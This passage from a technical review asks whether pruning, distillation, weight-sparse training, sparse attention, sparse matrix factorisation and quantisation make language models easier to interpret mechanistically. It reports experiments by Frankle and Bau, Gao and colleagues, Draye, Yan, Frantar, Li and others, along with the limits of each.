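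Extra width stops helping at some point. A dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one entry would be active for each text, but its label would be very long, about 2,006 bits by the formula. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) Ayonrinde and colleagues also tried different widths on images of handwritten digits, keeping the reconstruction error the same. Narrow dictionaries learned small fragments, and very wide ones learned something close to whole digits from the training data. The width with the shortest description produced pen strokes, which many digits share.

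An explanation that takes few bits can still be hard to read, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require *independent additivity*. A person should be able to understand each feature separately, and an explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise, the reader has to consider combinations of features, and even 768 neurons form almost 295,000 pairs.

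Supporters of compression can accept all this, because a narrow network can still have a wide description. A researcher can compress a network and then train a wide SAE on the copy. Training the SAE should take less compute on a smaller network, and if the copy has dropped features, its dictionary may be shorter. But in this approach the SAE makes the copy readable, and compression helps only if the copy needs a simpler dictionary than the original.

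### Counting readable units in pruned networks

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) directly tested whether pruning changes how readable a network is. They considered three possibilities: pruning might make no difference, it might help by removing weights that hide a simpler function, or it might hurt by forcing the network to use compressed representations that people find harder to recognise.

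They used ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. Its units each scan an image for a pattern and produce a map of where they find it. To decide whether a unit was readable, Frankle and Bau used a method called *network dissection*, which compares these maps with a set of images in which people have labelled the pixels by colour, texture, object, scene and so on. The method enlarges each map to the size of the image and marks the places where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5 per cent. It then calculates

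score = pixels both marked and labelled / pixels marked or labelled

and counts the unit as interpretable if its score for some concept is above 0.05. This is a lenient standard. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, people have labelled 800 as "dog", and 100 pixels are in both groups, the score is 100/1,700, or 0.059, and the unit counts as a dog detector.

In each round, Frankle and Bau removed a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. They did this for three networks with different random starting points and counted the interpretable units among the 2,048 units in the last group of layers.

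The counts stayed level until only 16.8 per cent of the weights remained, then gradually declined. Frankle and Bau say that interpretability barely suffered until pruning had removed more than 90 per cent of the weights. The number of concepts followed the same pattern. So did accuracy, which matched the original network's until 16.8 per cent of the weights remained and was a percentage point lower when 10 per cent remained. Frankle and Bau concluded that the weights a network can lose without becoming less accurate are also unnecessary for its interpretability.

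Removing more than four-fifths of the weights did not reveal more readable units, which is evidence against a gain in readability. If the surplus weights had been obscuring simple detectors, the number of readable units should have risen. The result is also evidence against a loss, since the network could work with fewer weights without its concepts becoming scrambled.

Frankle and Bau's result is much weaker evidence about crowding, because they removed individual weights, which left the pruned networks with as many units as before and just as much room for features. They acknowledge that removing whole units might have a different effect, in either direction. Network dissection also examines one unit at a time and checks it against labelled concepts, so it misses features spread across several units and concepts that nobody labelled. It also doesn't measure how easily someone could trace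 a unit's inputs. A unit with a sixth of its connections might be much easier to trace and still get the same score.

For language models, some evidence comes from applying an SAE trained on the original to a pruned copy. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports that this works well for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B after pruning with Wanda, a method that keeps weights that are large or receive strong inputs. This is convenient for anyone who already has an SAE, but it also suggests that the copy is no simpler to describe. When Borobia and colleagues used Wanda to remove 30 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's weights, the average number of active SAE entries per token rose from 89 to 93, and the reconstruction became slightly worse.

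### Explanations that are false of the original

Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to any limit in different ways. One keeps a running total, while the other multiplies the limit by the next whole number and halves the result. Both give the same answer for every limit, such as 5,050 for 100, but only the first has a running total that someone could interfere with.

A network and its compressed copy could differ in the same way, so even a clear explanation that is correct about the copy could be wrong about the original. Páez accepts this limitation for toy surrogate models. These models show which outputs go with which inputs but contain no information about the original's algorithm. That may be enough for a patient who wants to know what would change a prediction, but mechanistic interpretability aims to explain the algorithm.

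Frankle and Bau's experiment shows how a pruned network can look the same overall while its parts change. After they removed 89 per cent of the weights, nearly 80 per cent of the original's interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 per cent of those still detected the same concept. A label taken from the pruned network would therefore be right for only about 56 per cent of the original's interpretable units. Their retraining method left the networks a good deal of freedom to change, and a gentler method might preserve more. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) compares GPT-2 with its distilled student, DistilGPT2, and reports that distillation can also rearrange a network.

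To answer the objection, researchers would have to use the copy to make predictions about the original and test them. According to Shi and colleagues, a mechanistically faithful explanation should predict how a network's internal workings and outputs respond to changed conditions, including conditions not used to develop the explanation. For example, a researcher might find that a certain attention head in the copy carries information about a sentence's subject to the verb. The researcher would then predict that ablating the corresponding head in the original makes the original choose the wrong verb form but leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. The researcher should also make predictions from an unrelated network with similar outputs. If those are equally accurate, the copy's success may reflect only what any network has to do to perform the task.

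Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) point out in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that an SAE applied to a pruned model could have an average score of 0.99 out of 1 for preserving the model's behaviour even if 5 per cent of the SAE's entries behaved incorrectly. They therefore also test whether individual features still respond to the right inputs and whether switching them off has the expected effect.

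A compressed copy can save researchers work even if they have to return to the original network, because checking a proposed circuit usually takes fewer tests than searching for one. If a copy had suggested the 68 connections that ACDC kept in GPT-2 Small, checking them in the original would have taken 68 tests instead of about 32,000. But these tests would miss any connection that the original uses and the copy has lost.

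Another possibility is to train the copy to be faithful. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) describes how to train a student to match the teacher's internal circuits as well as its outputs, and reports that the student's mechanisms came to resemble the teacher's. The method cannot replace the search for circuits, because someone has to find them in the teacher first. It may still help researchers study a known circuit in a smaller network.

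## The view that networks should be made sparser, not smaller

According to this view, a readable network has few connections per neuron, even if it needs more neurons. To explain a neuron, a person has to find out what feeds into it and what it affects. How long that takes depends much more on how many connections the neuron has than on how many other neurons there are. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has a million connections. A layer of 10,000 neurons with 20 inputs each has ten times as many neurons but only 200,000 connections, and a person can go through all 20 inputs to any one neuron.

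Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of larger, sparser ones, which also favours making networks sparser rather than smaller. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes training such networks directly, with many more neurons than usual but only a few dozen connections per neuron instead of thousands. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this with small language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Their networks are sparse from training onwards, whereas pruning usually zeroes weights in a trained dense network.

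### Training with a limit on connections

The networks resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels (a channel is one number in the list that the network keeps for each position). They learned to predict Python code that OpenAI's GPT-4 models had written.

At every step of training, Gao and colleagues adjust all the weights in the usual way, then keep only the largest in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The next step adjusts the zeros too, so a missing connection can return if its weight grows large enough to displace another. The limit on nonzero weights tightens gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest networks only about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. They limit activations less strictly, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero wherever a part of the network reads or writes.

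In a dense network, any neuron can read every channel, so the network can spread a concept such as "inside a string" across hundreds of channels without needing extra connections. In a sparse network, spreading a concept this way leaves fewer connections for other computations. Gao and colleagues therefore expected limiting the number of connections to discourage superposition.

The researchers left one component dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow any given token, which feeds straight into the output. The table is easy to understand, and it means the rest of the network doesn't have to memorise common pairs.

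### Isolating the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the network has to choose between two continuations of some code. In one, it chooses a single or a double quote to end a string. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. Each *node* in the circuit is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. ACDC, by comparison, treats a whole MLP as one node. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. One neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

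The search gives every node a switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. The search then looks for the switch settings that minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. A switch jumps from off to on, so it has no useful gradient, and the search borrows the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Gao and colleagues usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86. They also rescaled and shifted each pruned network's output scores before measuring the loss, and they admit it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

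A circuit that passes this test is *sufficient* for the task, since it works with everything else frozen. To test whether it is also *necessary*, Gao and colleagues froze only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network running, and performance on the tasks collapsed. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, for example if the network contains a second copy of the same mechanism.

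Gao and colleagues ran the same search on a dense network that predicted code about as well as a sparse one. The circuits in the sparse network were roughly 16 times smaller on average, whatever task loss they had to reach.

### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for closing a string is simple enough to follow from start to finish. In the test examples, the string opens inside a function call, as in print("hello"), and the opening bracket and quote mark form a single token.

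Two neurons in the first MLP matter. One responds to both kinds of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type of quote. Each writes its result to its own channel in the residual stream.

Several layers later, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. At the last position, where the network has to predict the closing quote, the head's query is positive and nearly constant. If the query is q, and position j has key kⱼ and value vⱼ, the head computes

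output = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

Suppose there are 20 positions, and q·k is 6 at the opening quote and 0 everywhere else. The opening quote then receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 19), or about 96 per cent, of the attention. If the type is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the output is about +0.96 or −0.96. The network predicts a double quote if the output is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

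The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, including those the circuit doesn't use. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out the circuit from the weights alone, without examples of the task. They found that only some of the nodes mean the same thing across all the training data.

They interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day on each. One circuit determines whether a nested list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head turns the average into a yes-or-no answer.

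Averaging is a poor way to count open brackets because the result shrinks as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the network should treat a long nested list as flat. When Gao and colleagues lengthened the lists, the unpruned network started to leave out the second closing bracket. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, it made the opposite mistake and added a second closing bracket. Dense networks of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. These results are good evidence for the explanation because it predicted mistakes in the full network, not just in the pruned circuit.

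But the nested-list circuit is much harder to separate from the rest of the network. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would probably be hard to trace without examples of the task.

### The cost of sparsity

In a network of fixed size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the network worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues made the circuits smaller and the predictions better by widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. This spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. The approach is the reverse of compression, since adding neurons makes the network easier to interpret.

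Gao and colleagues have not found a way to keep these benefits beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's size. They also caution that circuit size is only a proxy for how well a person can understand a network, and that in more complicated tasks, concepts are still spread across several nodes that also have other functions.

Sparse networks also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of comparable ability. Hardware is part of the reason. An H100 graphics processor can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion when the numbers are scattered, as the nonzero weights in a sparse network are. The training method adds to the inefficiency by leaving many neurons permanently inactive. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect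 these networks ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

In a forum post announcing the work, leogao (2025) (Leo Gao's username) wrote that the method would probably never train the most capable models directly. The main hope is to build one fully interpretable network of moderate ability, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, whose circuits researchers could then look for in larger models. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense transformers share many circuits, and they have some early evidence. Their sparse networks have difficulty predicting largely the same tokens as dense networks do, with about as much overlap as between two dense networks. But networks can have difficulty with the same tokens without predicting them in the same way.

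### Whether the circuits are faithful

In 2026, another researcher repeated the experiments with networks trained on simple English stories. The sparse networks usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. But when the task was to choose between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse networks had smaller circuits. The researcher also found four kinds of evidence that a pruned circuit can misrepresent the network it came from.

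One piece of evidence came from a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the network reads the word "when" followed by a name and an action, and has to continue with "he" or "she". The researcher changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95 per cent accurate, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. The larger number is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour that nothing in training would have taught the network.

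Pruned circuits can also leave out important steps that the full network uses. In the ordinary pronoun task, an attention head in the full network found the name by attending strongly to it. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every position. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

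Some nodes even changed their meaning. One node was negative for female names in one circuit but positive for male names in the full network. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but its activation at the end of a sentence did not distinguish them in the full network.

The last kind of evidence is that pruned circuits can behave differently from the full network on new inputs. The task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the network should continue with "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The researcher ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. When both names had the same gender, the full network gave the right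 pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must have been matching the first name. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, which suggests that they relied on the second name alone.

All four problems could arise because the search rewards a circuit for being small and getting the right answers, but not for computing them the way the full network does. With thousands of switches to set, the search can find combinations of frozen nodes whose effects happen to produce the right output. The replication also found a loophole in how transformers rescale their activations before each step. When pruning makes the activations smaller, the rescaling magnifies whatever is left. Holding the scale at the full network's values made the circuits much larger. It also improved their answers on same-gender sentences in a larger network, but worsened them in a smaller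 one.

Unlike the original work, the replication switched nodes off by setting them to zero rather than to their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that using averages might have been more faithful, although a circuit for the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The researcher criticized the pruning method but drew no conclusion about whether training sparse networks is worthwhile.

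Gao and colleagues conceded part of this in their original paper, saying that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test and that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter one, causal scrubbing. Among other things, causal scrubbing replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on some other text, which should make no difference if the activation is irrelevant. They argued that freezing nodes at their averages was still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, since unnatural activations should usually harm performance. The nonsense task is a counterexample to that argument, at least for nodes set to zero. Their nested-list circuit has better support than most because it correctly predicted mistakes in the unpruned network.

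Another researcher suggested switching off random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to disrupt the circuit as much as possible. A circuit that worked only because a particular combination of nodes was frozen would then fail.

### Describing single weights

Researchers can also test the readability of sparse networks without pruning them to a task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) reports an attempt to describe individual weights across all the text a network handles. The method removes one weight, finds the positions where the network's predictions change most, and asks a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. For one weight in a network from Gao and colleagues, the rule was that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

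To test a rule, the method removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and calculates

share recovered = (loss without the weight − loss with it partly restored) / (loss without the weight − loss of the intact network)

If a rule is good, restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule does not apply should recover no more than 25 per cent. The rule must also apply to at most half of all positions, or it could succeed because the weight was restored almost everywhere.

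The researchers compared two sparse networks with two dense ones. On text that the language model had not seen when it wrote the rules, between 17 and 35 per cent of the sparse networks' nonzero weights passed, compared with 5 to 9 per cent in the dense networks. In a stricter version, they scored each weight on ten separate samples of text and counted only those that passed reliably. The share fell to between 12 and 31 per cent in the sparse networks and almost to zero in the dense ones, because much of the dense networks' original score had depended on which text the researchers used.

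These percentages depend on the method. Replacing the language model that writes the rules changed them by up to about 30 percentage points, although the sparse networks always did better. The rules also have to be short tests on nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83, above the pass mark of 0.75, when the rule could also use tokens up to eight positions back. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have simple roles that the rules could not express.

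The successful rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes, and most of the nonzero weights in the sparse networks still have no reliable description. Even so, the result is evidence that sparsity makes a network easier to interpret, and it doesn't depend on the pruning method that the replication criticised.

### Bridges to an existing network

A sparse network trained from scratch isn't a copy of any other network. To make one that can serve as a surrogate, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one and connected the two with *bridges*. Each bridge has an encoder, which maps the dense network's activations to the sparse network's, and a decoder, which maps them back. They placed one bridge before every attention step and every MLP. Each works like an SAE whose dictionary entries are the sparse network's channels.

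The sparse network still learns to predict code, but training also rewards three kinds of agreement with the original. Each bridge has to translate activations accurately in both directions. The final output should also be close to the original's, as measured by KL divergence, both when the original runs up to some point and the sparse network finishes, and when the sparse network starts and the original finishes. With four layers, there are eight places where either network could run, which gives 256 possible mixtures, but training covers only those that switch once from one network to the other.

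This requirement is stricter than matching the original's final answers, because a surrogate that reached the same answers by unrelated steps could not easily pass its intermediate results to the original. The surrogate also needs more computation than the original, so it can help only by being easier to interpret.

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on an original with four layers. In a sparse network coupled to it, they chose a channel that records the type of quote. They calculated how that channel's activation would change if a double quote became a single one, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the original:

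change in the original = s × (activation for single − activation for double) × d

Here d is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel, and s is the strength of the change, from 0 to 1. The original model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote, even though the string had opened with a double one.

The other test used a second sparse network, coupled to the same original. In Python, "while True" needs a colon after it, but "return True" ends the line. Gao and colleagues found a channel that records whether a line began with a word such as "while" or "if". Changing it made the original more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

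Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They chose both channels by hand, and both tasks were simple. The tests show that the sparse network can be used to find directions that matter in the original, but not that the original uses the same circuits. For larger models, they suggest training a bridged network only on a narrow but important kind of input, such as text involving deception, because covering all inputs would take too much compute.

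### Making attention sparse after training

Researchers can also start from the original network's weights and train it to use fewer connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this for attention alone in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They removed links through which an attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, rather than weights. The network can use different links for each input.

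In an ordinary transformer, every head gives at least a little attention to every earlier position. Draye and colleagues put a gate on each link, which opens with probability

P(open) = 1 / (1 + exp(−q·k))

where q and k are the query and key at the two positions. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on condition that the network's loss stays below a target. While the loss is below the target, the pressure to close gates increases, and when the loss rises above it, the pressure eases. Draye and colleagues also trained the copy to match the original's output probabilities, which made training more stable.

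They applied the method to GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its attention links and OLMo kept 0.44 per cent. In a 64-token text, an attention head has 2,080 possible links from a token to itself or an earlier one, so 0.22 per cent would leave about five.

Performance fell slightly. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48 in the original, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. These increases correspond to perplexities about 2 and 4 per cent higher. OLMo largely kept its scores on a range of standard tests, but neither the losses nor the test scores show how often the copies gave the same answers as the originals.

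The copies had simpler circuits. In a task where GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 61 of the original's attention heads to account for 90 per cent of its preference for the right letter, but only 9 of the copy's. Across all the tasks, the copies' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. When the prompt was "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the copy carried most of the information from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

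It is less clear what the 9 heads show about the original's 61. Draye and colleagues say their method lets the network reorganise its connections, so some of the 9 may do work that other heads did in the original. The copy would then show a simple way to do the task, but not the way the original did it. The weights and the MLPs also remain dense, so the method makes it easier to see where information moves than what happens to it there.

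### Splitting a matrix into two sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried to stay closer to the original's weights. Their method replaces each weight matrix W with the product of two matrices that contain many zeros:

W ≈ AB

Low-rank factorisation also replaces one matrix with two, but it saves weights by making the middle stage between them narrow. With sparse factors, the middle stage can stay about as wide as the original matrix's full rank, and the savings come from zeros in the two matrices. Each number in the middle stage is a unit that researchers can study or switch off. It depends only on the inputs for which its column of A is nonzero, and affects only the outputs for which its row of B is nonzero.

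An algorithm chooses A and B so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of the network's activations, while keeping the number of nonzero entries within a fixed limit. It improves A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed, and repeats. Another version uses only the weights, but it usually preserves the network's behaviour less well when the limit is tight.

Yan and colleagues first replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small. Their method needed a few thousand tokens of text to reach a low error, while the alternatives needed about a million. One alternative was a *transcoder*, an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP using a few active features at a time. At matched error, the sparse matrices gave circuits with fewer connections on all four tasks.

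These units are much less sparse than the neurons that Gao and colleagues trained. The matrix W has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. If A and B together have half as many nonzero entries as W, and there are about 768 units, each unit still has around 1,500 connections. That is too many for a person to read through, unlike the 41 edges around the string-closing circuit.

To see whether small errors would build up, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. They then retrained the nonzero entries without allowing new connections, and compared the result with a sparse network trained from scratch. Both networks had 26.8 million nonzero weights in these matrices, roughly a third as many as the original.

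| Network | Tokens of text used | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sparse matrices, before retraining | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse matrices, after retraining | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

The retrained copy matched the sparse network trained from scratch after training on less than 1 per cent as much text, although it started with everything GPT-2 Small had already learned. The two networks had circuits of similar size on two of the four tasks. On the other two, freezing the circuit in the network trained from scratch barely reduced its performance or improved it, so the circuit was not necessary for those tasks. These results are weak evidence about the networks in the original study, the sparsest of which kept only 1 weight in 1,000.

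Yan and colleagues measured each circuit against the replacement it came from, not against the original network. This matters more after retraining, because the retrained copy may no longer compute its answers as the original did. Like Gao and colleagues, they used average activations to switch units off, so their circuits could have similar problems with faithfulness. However, they ranked units by their estimated effect on the answer instead of searching for the best combination, which gives the method less opportunity to find a misleading one.

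A matrix can usually be split into two sparse ones in more than one way. Yan and colleagues warn that the units can depend on the sample of text, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries allowed, so two researchers could extract different circuits from the same network. They examined six high-ranking units in a circuit for choosing a number larger than an earlier one, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They also tested the method on Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one matrix, so errors could not build up from layer to layer.

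## Storing weights at lower precision

Quantisation leaves about as many parts and connections to explain as before. It could still help interpretation if coarse weights led networks to compute in simpler ways, but it could hinder interpretation if it changed how the network works.

### Rounding to a grid

The simplest method, uniform quantisation, allows only evenly spaced values. It divides each weight w by a step size s, rounds to the nearest whole number, and multiplies by s again:

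q = round(w / s)

ŵ = s × q

The computer stores a small whole number q for each weight and one step size for each row of weights. Engineers often choose the step size so that the largest weight in the row gets the highest possible value of q.

Suppose a row has four weights and q can be any whole number from −3 to 3. The largest weight is 0.70, so the step is 0.70/3, or about 0.233.

| Weight | Weight ÷ step | q | Rounded weight |
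|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 3.00 | 3 | 0.70 |
| −0.32 | −1.37 | −1 | −0.23 |
| 0.11 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | −0.21 | 0 | 0 |

Coarse rounding also prunes the network, because any weight smaller in magnitude than half a step becomes zero. Here it removes two of the four connections. With 8 bits, the levels would run from −127 to 127, the step would be about 0.0055, and all four weights would stay nonzero.

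Rounding a long row of weights can remove a large share of its connections. If 4,096 weights follow a bell curve, the largest is typically about 3.8 standard deviations from zero. Rounding then zeroes about 1 per cent of the weights at 8 bits, a fifth at 4 bits, nearly half at 3 bits and 94 per cent at 2 bits (where the levels are −1, 0 and 1). At 3 bits, a neuron would still keep about 2,000 of its 4,096 inputs, whereas neurons in the sparse networks that Gao and colleagues trained have only a few dozen.

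### Outliers and error compensation

One unusually large weight can make rounding much less accurate for the rest of its row. Adding a fifth weight of 7.0 to the four in the table would increase the step to 2.33, and the original four would all round to zero. Engineers therefore often give each small group of weights its own step size, or keep the most sensitive weights at 16 bits.

Large activations increase the effect of rounding, because the network multiplies each weight's rounding error by that weight's input. An error of 0.05 changes the output by 0.05 when the input is 1, but by 5 when the input is 100. A good rounding method should therefore account for the inputs.

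GPTQ, a widely used method from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, does this. For each weight matrix W, it looks for a rounded matrix Ŵ that minimises

‖WX − ŴX‖²

where X contains the inputs that W receives on a sample of text. GPTQ rounds one column at a time, and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to cancel as much of the error as it can. After it rounds a weight w to ŵ, the remaining weights in the row change by

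change = −(w − ŵ) / [H⁻¹]ww × (column w of H⁻¹)

where H = 2XXᵀ records how strongly the inputs vary together. The method descends from Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon, which adjusts the remaining weights in the same way after deleting one.

In the example, suppose the second and fourth inputs are nearly always equal, so only the sum of their weights matters. The original weights, −0.32 and −0.05, add up to −0.37. Plain rounding turns them into −0.23 and 0, so the sum is off by 0.14. GPTQ rounds −0.32 to −0.23, then moves the other weight from −0.05 to −0.14 to compensate. That weight now rounds to −0.23, so the sum is −0.47, which is off by 0.10.

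The copy's output is closer to the original's, but a connection that was almost absent is now as strong as the second one. Reading the copy's weights one by one would therefore give a wrong idea of the original.

Frantar and colleagues tested GPTQ on OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. The table shows its perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

| Bits per weight | Plain rounding | GPTQ |
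|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 (original) | 8.34 | 8.34 |
| 4 | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| 3 | 7,300 | 8.68 |

GPTQ needed only 128 passages of web text and about four hours on one graphics processor. Lower precision usually degraded smaller models more. For example, the perplexity of a model with 350 million weights rose from 22.00 to 24.24 at 4 bits.

*Task-Circuit Quantization* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2025) combines GPTQ with an idea from circuit discovery. It scores each weight for a particular task by multiplying the weight's size, the effect on the loss of changing it slightly, and the distance that rounding would move it. The highest-scoring weights, usually about 0.35 per cent of the total, stay at 16 bits. At about 2 bits per weight, Llama 3 8B compressed this way scored 49 per cent on MMLU, compared with 27 per cent using ordinary GPTQ, 67 per cent for the original model and 25 per cent for guessing.

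This suggests that a small share of the weights matters far more than the rest, and researchers might use a list of them to decide where to look for a circuit. But 0.35 per cent of 8 billion is still 28 million weights. The score also depends on where the grid falls, so an important weight that lies close to a grid level gets a score near zero.

### Training at low precision

GPTQ rounds a network's weights after training. Engineers can also round the weights during training, so that the network learns to work with coarse values. But a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to update the weight.

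The usual solution is the *straight-through estimator*. The computer keeps a full-precision version of every weight but uses the rounded version to calculate the network's output. It then updates the full-precision version as if no rounding had happened. Small updates add up until the weight rounds to a different value.

BitNet, a family of transformers designed for this kind of training, has a binary version with weights of −1 or 1 and a ternary version that also allows 0. The binary version compares each weight with the average of its matrix and keeps only the sign of the difference. The ternary version divides each weight by the average absolute weight, rounds, and limits the result to between −1 and 1. The four weights in the example have an average absolute value of 0.295, so if they were the whole matrix, the ternary version would turn them into 1, −1, 0 and 0.

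The timing of the rounding matters a great deal for interpretation. A network rounded after training still gets its computations from the original network, even if rounding damages them, but one trained at low precision from scratch has no original to get them from.

### What an interpreter gains

Quantisation reduces the hardware and time needed to study large models. At 3 bits per weight, OPT-175B takes up about 63 gigabytes, so Frantar and colleagues could run it on one graphics processor instead of five. The quantised model did as many multiplications as before but produced text about three times as fast, because the processor had less data to move.

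But rounding can break researchers' tools. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to speed up ACDC, the automated search for circuits, by reducing GPT-2's weights and activations from 32 bits to 8. The search became much less accurate because removing a single connection often changed the output by too little for the 8-bit format to record.

Adding numbers causes a similar problem. The format that Wang and colleagues used has only three bits for the fractional part of a number, so between 8 and 16 it can represent only whole numbers. If an attention head adds 0.4 to a channel of the residual stream that already holds 8, the result rounds back to 8, and the head appears to do nothing.

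Wang and colleagues kept the head under test at 32 bits, the other heads at 8 bits, and the rest of the network at 16 bits. On a standard measure of classification, their method scored more than 40 per cent higher than plain 8-bit rounding at finding the connections in known circuits. It used about 80 per cent less time and over 30 per cent less memory than the original search. These savings are useful, but researchers still have to interpret the same circuit.

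### Binary and ternary transformers

Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, tested whether discrete weights lead a network to learn a simpler algorithm. The task was modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. People can do this with a simple discrete rule: add the numbers, then subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. Li hoped that networks with discrete weights might learn something similar.

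Full-precision transformers usually learn a method based on Fourier transforms instead. They represent each number as an angle and use trigonometry to add the angles. In one version of this algorithm, the score for each possible answer c is roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

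Li trained binary and ternary transformers with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. These networks followed BitNet's design and matched the dimensions of a full-precision network that other researchers had already reverse-engineered. All the networks showed *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only later learns to handle new ones, but they did so only when training penalised large weights. The binary networks tended to grok sooner and memorise less at the start.

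The low-precision networks also appeared to learn similar algorithms. A few frequencies stood out in both the matrix that encodes the input numbers and the output scores, but there was more noise. Simple formulas with a single frequency describe most of the full-precision network's neurons well, but they fitted the binary network's neurons noticeably worse. The ternary network fell in between. Li concluded that the low-precision networks were no easier to interpret and seemed harder. Li took this as evidence against using low-precision networks to make language models more interpretable.

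Modular addition is a good test of whether coarse weights encourage discrete algorithms, so the negative result is some evidence that they don't. However, Li did not round the matrices that encode the inputs and produce the output scores, because the networks failed to train when these were binary. These matrices can store sines and cosines at full precision, which makes the trigonometric method much easier to learn. A fully binary network might have needed another method. Li also could not determine which algorithm the networks had learned, because several algorithms use similar frequencies.

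Li also argues more generally that a binary network is unlikely to learn a better algorithm than a full-precision network, because a full-precision network can represent any binary network by using the same weights. But a restriction can change what training finds without adding to what a network can represent. A full-precision network can also represent any sparse network, yet Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits when they forced networks to be sparse.

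Results from a single toy task are also weak evidence about language models, which handle many tasks at once and store many facts. Li trained every network from scratch, so the experiment does not show whether a trained network keeps its algorithm when its weights are rounded.

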